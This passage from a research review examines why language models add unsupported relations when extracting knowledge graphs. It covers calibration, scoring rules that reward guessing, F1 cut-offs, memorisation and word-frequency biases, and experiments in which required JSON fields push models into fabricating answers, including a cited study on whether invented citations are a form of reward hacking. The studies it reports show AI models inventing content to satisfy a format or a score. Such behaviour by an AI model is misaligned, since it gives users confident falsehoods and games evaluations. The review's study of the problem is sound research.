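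This is strong evidence that overconfidence and poor extraction can occur separately, at least in a model whose cut-off researchers can adjust. Confidence scores can still help improve precision. Kumar and colleagues used agreement among five differently worded prompts as a confidence score, which ranked the larger models' answers better, with an AUROC of 0.77. Requiring a score of at least 0.8 removed 45% of the edges and raised precision from 0.250 to 0.331. F1 barely changed, from 0.314 to 0.310, because the filter also removed some correct edges.

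Training a model to state its confidence more accurately can have the same limitation. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for accurate confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. Before training, fewer than 5% of its confidence scores were below 0.5. It rarely produced low scores during training either, so it had little chance to learn when they were appropriate, and it mostly shifted between a few high values. Ranking improved when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples with a wide range of confidence scores, including low scores for its own wrong answers.

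A chat model's stated confidence may also differ from whatever determines what it asserts. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates accuracy from a model's internal activity and adjusts the stated confidence to match. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, so the models had information about their likely errors that their stated scores didn't reflect. In CALON, the probability that the researchers corrected also determines whether a relation enters the graph. In a chat model, by contrast, a score of 90% next to a triple could be habitual wording, and the model might have asserted the triple just as readily with a score of 30%.

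## Why a well-calibrated model could still assert too much

If a model is penalized as much for leaving out a relation, true or not, as for asserting a false one, including the relation gives it a better expected score even at 10% confidence. A model with perfectly accurate confidence could then return a list of mostly false relations.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument about questions with a single answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The different dates suggest that the model had little confidence in any of them, but it answered every time.

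### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with p = 1/365, scores higher on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

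*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the same paper, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Deducting a point for each error would reverse the order, giving o4-mini −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

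A penalty gives a model a reason to stay silent when it is unsure. Suppose each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. The average gain from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering gains points on average only when confidence is above t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) Ordinary grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

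"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) also argues that models learn to make some errors before anyone grades them, while they are learning to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This argument applies less to extraction, because the evidence is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to remember it.

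### What models do when the prompt states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. In the 2026 version, they tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

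A low confidence threshold for answering could also produce these negative scores, which the paper treats as a sign of strong overconfidence. With no stated penalty, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong. If it had given the same answers with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, it would have scored 0.71 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.13, however accurate its confidence was.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models hardly respond to a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, twelve versions of four such models declined 20% of the questions on average. An added instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, when it should have increased it.

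Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. So accurate confidence would not have been enough to make these models answer selectively. Some of them partly relied on their own estimate instead of the one supplied, so the test doesn't fully isolate how they used the threshold. The frontier models did respond to the threshold, so the result may not apply to them.

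Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that another reason models keep guessing is that withholding uncertain answers also removes correct ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, a typical figure for factual questions. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%. Developers who want a useful model may therefore accept a low confidence threshold for answering.

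### From one answer to a list of relations

Kalai and colleagues deal only briefly with answers that contain several claims. They suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. Counting any falsehood as an error is too coarse for extraction, because a list with one false relation would count the same as a list with 20.

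The argument applies better if we treat each candidate relation as a separate question and omitting it as not answering. Recall does not penalize false relations, so a model scored on recall does best by asserting every possible relation, while one scored on precision does best by asserting only the most probable relation.

Yes-or-no questions about pairs of events work differently, because a correct "no" earns a point. When answers are scored by accuracy, "yes" is the better answer only if the chance of a relation is above 50%. About 4% of the pairs in Causal-TimeBank are causal, so a well-calibrated model that maximised accuracy would usually answer "no". GPT-4 accepted 61% of the non-causal pairs in Gao and colleagues' test, and a reward for accuracy can't explain this unless GPT-4 was also overconfident. The theory better fits prompts that ask for a list, where correctly leaving out a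 relation earns nothing.

### The cut-off that maximises F1

Researchers usually score lists of relations by F1, which penalises false relations only lightly when the extractor is weak. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1.

The reason is simple. Let A be the number of relations asserted, G the number in the gold annotation and M the number that match. Then:

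F1 = 2M / (A + G)

Adding a relation that has probability p of being correct adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises the fraction only if 2p is greater than its current value, so p must exceed F1/2. A program can start with the most probable relation and work down until the next one falls below half the current F1. (This ignores chance variation in the counts, which matters little in a large collection.)

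If the best achievable F1 is 0.30, the cut-off is 0.15, so the program should include some relations that are probably false. The table shows an invented collection in which an extractor considers 570 candidate relations, of which 30 are true. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, so five of the ten relations to which it assigns 50% confidence are true. The last three columns give the scores if it asserts every relation in that row and the rows above.

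| Confidence | Candidates | True | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 16% | 50 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3% | 500 | 15 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The list with the highest F1 contains 70 relations, more than twice as many as the gold annotation. Of those 70, 55 are false, so its precision is 0.21. Stopping after 20 relations would raise precision to 0.35 and reduce F1 only from 0.30 to 0.28. Choosing a system by F1 can therefore greatly reduce precision for a very small gain in F1.

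F1 works like Kalai and colleagues' penalty with the threshold t set to F1/2. At an F1 of 0.30, this is equivalent to deducting 0.15/0.85, or 0.18 points, for each false relation. At an F1 of 0.90, the deduction is 0.82 points. To maximize F1, a worse extractor should therefore assert relations more freely. In the extreme case, Lipton and colleagues showed that a classifier that cannot tell positive cases from negative ones gets its best expected F1 by labelling everything positive. If 5% of pairs are related, asserting a relation for every pair gives an F1 of about 0.095, and asserting one for a random half gives about 0.091.

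Similarly, Llama3 said yes to nearly every pair of events in Tan and colleagues' study. But it could tell some related pairs from unrelated ones, and its overall score, which is similar to F1, was higher when it was asked "which relation?" and asserted fewer relations. With the yes-or-no question, it therefore asserted many more relations than F1 rewards.

### The confidence of the false relations

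An overconfident model and a well-calibrated model with a low threshold for asserting relations could return the same 70 relations, but with different confidence. In the invented collection, the well-calibrated model's average confidence in the 55 false relations is only 20%, and 50 of them have a confidence of 20% or less. An overconfident model might give the same relations 80% or 90%.

The measurements so far fit overconfidence better than a low threshold for asserting relations. For example, ChatGPT's stated confidence in its wrong relations on ACE05 averaged 76%. However, stated confidence may not determine what a chat model asserts, and a model can also have both faults.

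### Where such a low bar could come from

Researchers can tune a small classifier's numerical cut-off to maximise F1, but a chat model has no such cut-off. A single article is also not enough to determine the right cut-off, which depends on the F1 for the whole collection. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a prediction with a probability of 10% is worth making if it is the most probable one in the collection. If all the others have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to 0.67, so the cut-off is half that, about 0.33, and the model should leave out the same prediction.

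Most language models have also not been trained to maximise F1 for extraction, and even specialised training often has another goal. *The Answer Lies Within* (2025) trained models to classify relations with a reward for accuracy. Before this training, prompted models already had high recall and lower precision. *AutoGraph-R1* (2025) tested an F1 reward for building knowledge graphs, but the F1 was for a system's answers to questions using the graph. This reward fluctuated too much for the model to learn from it.

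When Sun rewarded Qwen3-8B mostly for F1 on the triples, the model asserted 18% fewer relations on DocRED. The training seems to have raised the model's threshold for asserting a relation, which suggests that it had been asserting more relations than would maximise F1. Optimising for F1 is therefore unlikely to have caused the model's original tendency to assert too much, at least in this model.

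F1 may have an indirect influence through tests of general knowledge. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, notes that its F-score rewards guessing when a model is more than 50% confident. The exact cut-off is lower, because the half-F1 rule applies here too. When Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) introduced *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, at 55.6%. A guess was therefore worthwhile for that model at a confidence above about 28%. Developers still use this score, for example in *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model.

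General training that rewards correct answers is a more plausible source of a low threshold for making assertions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" during training and found that a moderate reward could substantially reduce wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained models to follow confidence thresholds given in the prompt, after earlier attempts had failed. These results show that rewards can change how readily a model answers, but not that ordinary training made models answer too readily. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey, still lists this as a hypothesis that needs randomised tests of different rewards.

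An experiment on invented citations is closer to extraction, because a model can add a citation, like a relation, to fulfil a request. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) gave 900 questions to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but reduced it in the three base models, which had no post-training. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A scoring model based only on surface features of the citations scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

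A reward for answers that look well supported could explain this result, but Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest and found no sign of this. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that reliably supplies what a prompt asks for will supply citations even when it has none. Similarly, a prompt that asks for a list of relations could lead a model to assert them on weaker evidence, even without any reward for false ones.

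## Experiments that change the text or the names in it

A model that fails to detect missing evidence should go on asserting a relation after researchers remove the words that support it. Researchers test this by altering a text so that it no longer supports a relation the model learned in training. They also replace the names in a text but keep its logic, so that a relation still follows from the text but can't have been in the training data. A model that relies on memory will keep asserting the relation when researchers remove only the support, and will often stop when they change only the names. A model that relies on the text will stop in the first case and continue in the second.

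### Random premises for remembered statements

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) began this line of experiments. It tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a conclusion. Checking a triple against a text requires much the same judgement.

In one pair, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the conclusion "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers kept the names but swapped in a random predicate from another pair, which changed the premise to "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion is still true, but it no longer follows from the premise, so every "yes" in this test counts as a false positive. In a knowledge graph, such a false positive would be an imported relation.

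To find out what each model remembered, the researchers presented every conclusion on its own and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They call a conclusion "attested" if the model answers "true". With random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly said that the conclusion followed from the premise for 41.3% of the attested conclusions and 18.8% of the others, so it was 2.2 times as likely to make this error when it already took the conclusion to be true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues call this tendency attestation bias.

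Some of the test items are faulty. When the researchers checked the random premises by hand, 9.6% did entail the conclusion and another 3.8% were undecidable. If these accidental entailments were spread evenly and GPT-3.5 accepted all of them, removing them would raise its ratio from 2.2 to about 3.4. But they may be more common among attested conclusions, because a very general statement is both easy to recognise as true and easy to support by accident. In that case, the ratio would overstate the bias.

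Preference training can't be the source of this bias, because LLaMA and PaLM had only learned to predict text. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true did little to remove the bias. Its false-positive rates fell only to 39.0% and 17.6%, and the ratio between them didn't change.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the bias does harm only when the model doesn't also recognise the premise as true, since true premises tend to have true conclusions. This holds on average, but in the altered pair about Bush, both statements are true and the premise still doesn't entail the conclusion.

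### New names in the same sentences

Attested and unattested conclusions differ in more than familiarity, so McKenna and colleagues also ran tests that changed only the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference still holds if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. They replaced the original names with type labels such as "location X", with names that are rare in news text, and with names that are common in it.

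Half the pairs in this test are true entailments, so the published precision and recall determine the false-positive rate, the sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). A negative c means the model tends to answer "yes".

| Names, GPT-3.5 | Entailments accepted | Non-entailments accepted | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 56% | 62.4% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Type labels | 75.7% | 41% | 65.1% | 0.9 | −0.2 |
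| Rare names | 66.5% | 35% | 65.5% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Common names | 55.3% | 25% | 68.8% | 0.8 | +0.3 |

GPT-3.5 leaned strongly towards "yes" with the original names but showed no lean with rare ones. If it had a low threshold for asserting relations in general, it would have leaned towards "yes" with rare names too, so in this test the low threshold was specific to familiar content. Common names in new combinations pushed GPT-3.5 towards "no", perhaps because it again judged the conclusion from memory and took the claim that Helsinki exports apples to be false.

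Hiding the names is a poor solution, however, because it usually lowers recall. Swapping in common names raised GPT-3.5's precision by six points but lowered its recall by 37. Recall also fell for PaLM (from 76% to between 51% and 59%) and, less sharply, for LLaMA. On RTE-1, an older test with more varied sentences, GPT-3.5's recall fell by less, but random names lowered PaLM's recall by only two points and rare names raised LLaMA's.

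### Common words

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias that doesn't depend on remembering facts. When they replaced names with type labels and used random premises, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to affirm a conclusion if its predicate was more common in English than the premise's. Favoring the more common predicate often works, because specific words entail general ones (anyone who sprints also runs) and general words are more common. But word frequency doesn't show whether two particular statements are related.

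Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the same bias in later models. They split a test set by whether word frequency pointed to the right answer. Llama-3-70B scored 84.3 when it did and 70.6 when it didn't, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Training on inference examples made the smaller Llama-3-8B more dependent on word frequency. Its score rose from 74.0 to 85.2 when frequency pointed to the right answer, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 when it didn't.

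This bias could matter for extraction because labels such as "caused" and "part of" are more common than most verbs in a news article. It would favour asserting those relations almost regardless of the text. Neither study tested whether this happens.

### Stories that contradict expectations

In an event graph of a local flood, general beliefs about what causes what are a more likely source of error than facts about George Bush. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested these beliefs, mainly in GPT-4o, with short stories built on a known chain of causes. In one story, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her euphoric, which improves her thinking. If asked whether the job led to her happiness, a model that follows the story should answer yes, although most people would expect a stressful job to have the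 opposite effect.

The researchers also built stories from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. A language model wrote some of the stories, and others consisted of real sentences from the database. The table gives percent accuracy separately for relations that did and did not conflict with the model's prior beliefs.

| Stories | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Order taken from an extracted graph |
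|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Generated, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Real sentences, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Real sentences, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Prior belief clearly influenced the direct answers. But in the paper's examples of conflict, the story supports a relation that is implausible given the model's prior belief, so following that belief means missing a real relation, which lowers recall. These examples are only indirect evidence about surplus relations. Direct evidence would require cases where a relation is plausible but the story doesn't support it.

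The better results in the last column agree with those Tan and colleagues got when Llama3 wrote a whole graph instead of judging pairs. But they can't show whether writing a graph reduces over-prediction, because Yamin and colleagues gave the model the events and asked it to arrange them in a chain. A chain of eight events always has seven links, so the model could get the order wrong but could not add extra links. In stories that mention effects before causes, the advantage also disappeared when the model answered from the story and its own graph together.

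In those back-to-front stories, the models often took the event mentioned earlier to be the cause, a shortcut that can create false relations even without relying on world knowledge. One story begins with a charity fundraiser, then explains that a wine tasting made it possible and that an art exhibition had led to the tasting.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that models often used only their stored knowledge when a question required them to combine it with a new assumption. Simple fine-tuning often damaged that knowledge.

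### Tests on relation extraction itself

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, moved pairs of names into sentences that express a different relation. They used only pairs whose original relation the model could name without any text. GPT-3.5 gave the relation in the new sentence 73.9% of the time and the remembered one 21.5% of the time. The memorisation ratio is the share of remembered answers among these two kinds:

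21.5 / (21.5 + 73.9) = 22.5%

For the much smaller Llama-2-7B it was 81.6%, though that model was poor at the task in general.

The ratio depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-3.5's ratio fell to 15.9% when the prompt told it to read the text, attributed the sentence to a narrator called Bob, and asked for the relation "in Bob's opinion". Adding worked examples with altered facts reduced it to 11.6%. Llama-2-7B's ratio fell to about 16% with such examples, but only to 69% with ordinary ones. Memory probably has less influence on everyday extraction than it had here, because the researchers selected relations that the models knew.

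Replacing one relation with another also differs from asserting a relation where the text has none. In Zhou and colleagues' example of the second error, the text says only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. When asked whether Gates founded Microsoft, GPT-3.5 answered yes, although the correct answer from that text was "I don't know". The problem predates chat models, and *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022) describes a specialised extraction model that labelled a pair of names "countries of residence" although the sentence stated no relation between them.

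Replacing the names in whole documents shows how much correct extraction depends on familiar names. Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, trained a small model, RoBERTa, on Re-DocRED and then replaced names in the test documents with similar ones. In the altered documents, the model found only 68.6% of the relations it had extracted correctly from the originals. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, since human checkers found five of 50 altered triples implausible. Training on altered documents as well raised the figure to 88.3% but lowered F1 on ordinary documents from 78.0% to 76.3%. The share of relations found again covers only missed relations, so it can't show whether unfamiliar names also reduced the number of false ones.

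In the most recent name-swapping test on relations, replacing the names lowered average scores by about 4 points on one dataset and by less than 2 on another. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, gave five small open models a sentence and asked which of three relations held between two names. The options were the correct relation, its reverse (such as "child" for "father") and an unrelated one. On sentences from the FewRel dataset, with a description of each relation in the prompt, the average score was 46.7 with the original names, 43.0 with invented ones and 42.6 with placeholders such as "XXX". On the second dataset, TekGen, the scores were 55.9, 55.0 and 54.1.

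Individual models varied far more, and not always as we would expect if they were relying on memory. In one version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 69.6% to 14.4% with invented names but only to 53.4% with placeholders, which remove every trace of the original name. The replacement program also missed some names, turning "Niels Bohr and his son Aage" into "Devin Rodriguez and his son Aage". Efeoglu and Paschke don't treat their results as direct evidence of memorisation. Every question had a correct relation among its options, so the test can't show whether familiar names cause models to assert relations that aren't there.

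### Newer models

The best evidence on recent models suggests that memory still affects how they read but seldom supplies the wrong answer directly. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They then made ten versions of every introduction with fictitious people, places, dates and numbers. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate overall, lost 7.8 points.

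Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers about the fictitious documents matched the real documents' answers. If the models had been reciting facts from memory, their wrong answers should have matched. For three models whose results the paper plots in detail, accuracy was lowest when about half the names were fictitious and partly recovered when all of them were. Mixing real and invented names seems to cause more conflict between what a model remembers and what the text says than inventing every name does.

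Some of the questions had no answer in the document, and these are the closest match to unsupported relations. If memory were the main reason models answer without evidence, fictitious names should make them decline more often. The change in correct refusals on reasoning questions ranged from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 4.2. Only three of the nine changes were statistically reliable, two rises and one fall. This is evidence against memory as the main cause of unsupported answers in recent models, at least when the prompt contains one clear question about one document.

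Shortcuts based on wording have lasted better. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 on newly written inference items that none of them could have seen. The models got at least 93% of the intact items right. The researchers then removed the nouns. Among items written in the style of MNLI, a popular inference benchmark, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on those where a simple classifier could guess the answer from the conclusion alone. With much of the evidence gone, the models apparently used cues in the conclusion.

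*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes separating memory from reading more drastically, by training a model from the start on text with placeholders instead of names. If such a model asserted unsupported relations about people or places, it could not be drawing on remembered facts about them.

### Whether a model can tell memory from text

An extraction program could discard relations that a model drew from its own knowledge if the model could identify them. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, and asked whether each answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. When the document stated that France's capital is Paris, the models answered "Paris" and named the document as the source. When the document was a sentence about snow, they also answered "Paris" but named their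 own knowledge as the source.

The researchers then altered the internal state that a model stores as it reads. Deleting or replacing the document's stored state after the model had answered never changed the source it reported. Copying in the stored state of the question and answer from another run, with identical words but a different document, changed the reported source every time. The report therefore depended on information stored while the model was answering, not on rereading the document. A follow-up question in the same conversation may be a poor way to make a model recheck its evidence.

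Afendulev and colleagues used only runs in which the original answer and report were as expected, so the experiment doesn't show that such reports are reliable in general. It is also unclear whether the stored traces record which source the model used or only whether the document contained the answer.

Output probabilities seem to contain little information about whether a model relied on memory. In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), standard signals based on them detected such reliance barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60. A method that also used the models' internal activity reached 0.71 to 0.95. A confidence score derived from word probabilities could therefore be high even for a relation the model took entirely from memory.

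### Confidence in the fact and confidence in the text

Whether an imported relation is a case of overconfidence depends on what the confidence refers to. Of the nine relations in the Marden example, five are true and three are supported by the news item. If a model gives each relation a confidence of 56%, that figure is well calibrated as a judgement about what happened in Marden, but 22 points too high as a judgement about what the item supports. A request for "confidence" next to each triple could mean either judgement.

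A model can thus have good reason to be confident that Bush is a politician from Texas and still be wrong that the premise supports this. In that case it has failed to detect that evidence is missing. It is also overconfident in the strict sense if it is just as confident that the premise supports the relation.

McKenna and colleagues did ask about support, and they used the probability of each answer as a confidence score. They measured how well this score separated entailments from non-entailments, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where relying on memory would give the right answer and 10.8 on pairs where it would give the wrong one. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. These results measure ranking, not calibration, but they show that a confidence cut-off would remove few of the errors that come from memory.

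Remembered facts can't account for every unsupported relation. The fake vulnerabilities planted in intrusion reports in Qian's study were not in the models' training data, yet the models linked some of them to the incident with high confidence. They may have relied on a general association between an incident and any vulnerability named in a report about it, much as a model may link a flood to a bridge closure because floods often close bridges. Changing the names would not remove that association. To test for it, researchers would have to write texts that mention a likely cause and a likely effect without indicating that the two are linked.

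## Experiments that change only the output format

Researchers can also keep the text and the question fixed and change only the format of the answer. Suppose a model's prose answer is that the text contains no evidence for a relation, but the model enters a definite value when it has to fill in a form. Overconfidence about the text is then unlikely to explain the entry, because the text was the same both times.

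### Schemas and escape values

Programs that use a model's output usually need it in a fixed structure, most often JSON. A developer describes the structure in a schema, which names the fields and the kind of value each can hold. Required fields must appear in every reply, and an enum limits a field to a list of permitted values, such as the relation types in an extraction task.

This schema asks how the power cut in the Marden example relates to the bridge closure:

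```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "relation": {"enum": ["caused", "part of", "happened before"]}
  },
  "required": ["relation"]
}
```

The news item supports none of the three values. It doesn't even make clear which event came first, so every reply that fits the schema asserts an unsupported relation. The next schema adds an escape value:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
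    "relation": {"enum": ["caused", "part of", "happened before", "no evidence"]}
  },
  "required": ["relation"]
}
```

Developers can also use null, JSON's marker for an empty value, as the escape value. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* says that users of OpenAI's version of this feature must mark every field as required and explicitly allow null in any field that may be empty. It also warns that models always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it. An escape value is easy to leave out by accident. In one of the guide's examples, a field's type allows null but its enum lists only "F" and "C", so null would be invalid under the rules of JSON Schema, though OpenAI's software may accept it.

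In Google's version, fields are optional by default. Google Cloud's *Structured output* says that when the prompt lacks the information needed, the model answers mainly from its training data. In an extraction task, the model would then import relations that the source text doesn't contain. The guide recommends allowing null to reduce hallucinations, but gives no measurements. In its example, the model returns null for Wednesday's wind speed because the weather report doesn't mention it.

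### How constrained decoding changes the probabilities

If the schema appears only in the prompt, a model can ignore it. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces it. A language model writes one token, or word piece, at a time, choosing according to the probability it gives each possible token. Before each choice, the decoding program rules out every token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the new probability of an allowed token s as:

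P_constrained(s) = P(s) / Z

Here Z is the total probability the model originally gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer about the power cut is a single token and that the model strongly favours "no evidence".

| Answer | Original probability | After the program rules out "no evidence" |
|---|---|---|
| no evidence | 90% | 0% |
| caused | 6% | 60% |
| happened before | 3% | 30% |
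| part of | 1% | 10% |

The model will now usually assert that the power cut caused the bridge closure, although it originally gave this a probability of 6%. A researcher who treated the rescaled 60% as the model's confidence would find severe overconfidence that came entirely from the output format.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't lower a model's expected accuracy if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer, because the constraint divides that answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. The proof doesn't apply when the schema excludes the correct answer. If two events are unrelated and the schema has no option such as "none", accuracy is always zero.

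### The same unanswerable question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions that their input could not answer. In the main test, the models received 40 invented social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves. The models had to describe how people had reacted, so any definite description was a fabrication.

Each model answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was JSON in which every field could be answered with "insufficient_evidence" or null. The third was JSON with required fields and no such option. Its fields included an enum for sentiment, a list with a minimum number of themes, and a representative reaction. A program scored the JSON by checking for definite values. A language model scored the prose, and a second model from a different developer agreed with 93% of its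 verdicts.

The table gives the percentage of replies that contained fabrications. Each figure is based on 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which are based on 53.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
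| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 fabricated in one of 40 prose replies. In structured output, it fabricated every time unless it had an escape value, in which case it never did. One of its fabricated replies described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from responses it had never seen. Of the last nine models in the table, all of which have public weights, eight fabricated at least 92% of the time even with escape values available. Only Gemma 4 26B used them fairly often.

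A model could avoid fabricating in the third format only by breaking it. Haiku broke the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. When asked for prose, however, it had fabricated in more than half of its replies. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in seven. So required fields don't make every model fabricate more, but a program that expects JSON would treat these refusals as errors.

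Usman also tested whether models would fabricate when constrained decoding prevented them from refusing in prose. Five of the open-weight models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without escape values and in 100% with them. In their 200 trials with escape values, the five models never used one for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, typically after inventing everything else. Usman concludes that the models use the escape value only where they don't have to give up an answer to do so. A simpler explanation is that a large number of likes suggests a positive reaction but gives little idea of how controversial a post was.

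### Fields that leave room for a disclaimer

A second test used 20 customer-support tickets whose phone calls had not been transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated information in every reply with required fields, and in none of its replies in prose or with escape values. When fields were required, it invented the customer's sentiment (an enum) in all 20 trials and complaints (a list) in three. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text and GPT-5.5 could write "no quote available".

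GPT-5.5 entered "frustrated" as the sentiment for a high-priority ticket from a customer who had already been in touch three times. That is a reasonable guess, but the ticket contains no description of the customer's mood.

The three Claude models fabricated nothing in the ticket test in any format. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in all 20 trials, while Opus returned JSON of its own design with a status of "insufficient_data". In the same format, Sonnet had fabricated in 90% of its replies about the social media posts, so a model's behaviour on one kind of content does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Usman suggests that the request for a customer's exact words made the fabrication more obvious.

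When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so their refusals were due to the missing evidence rather than a general reluctance to fill in forms. The control for the posts had three replies that agreed with one another, and the scoring model never marked a supported description of these replies as a fabrication.

### What the three formats show about overconfidence

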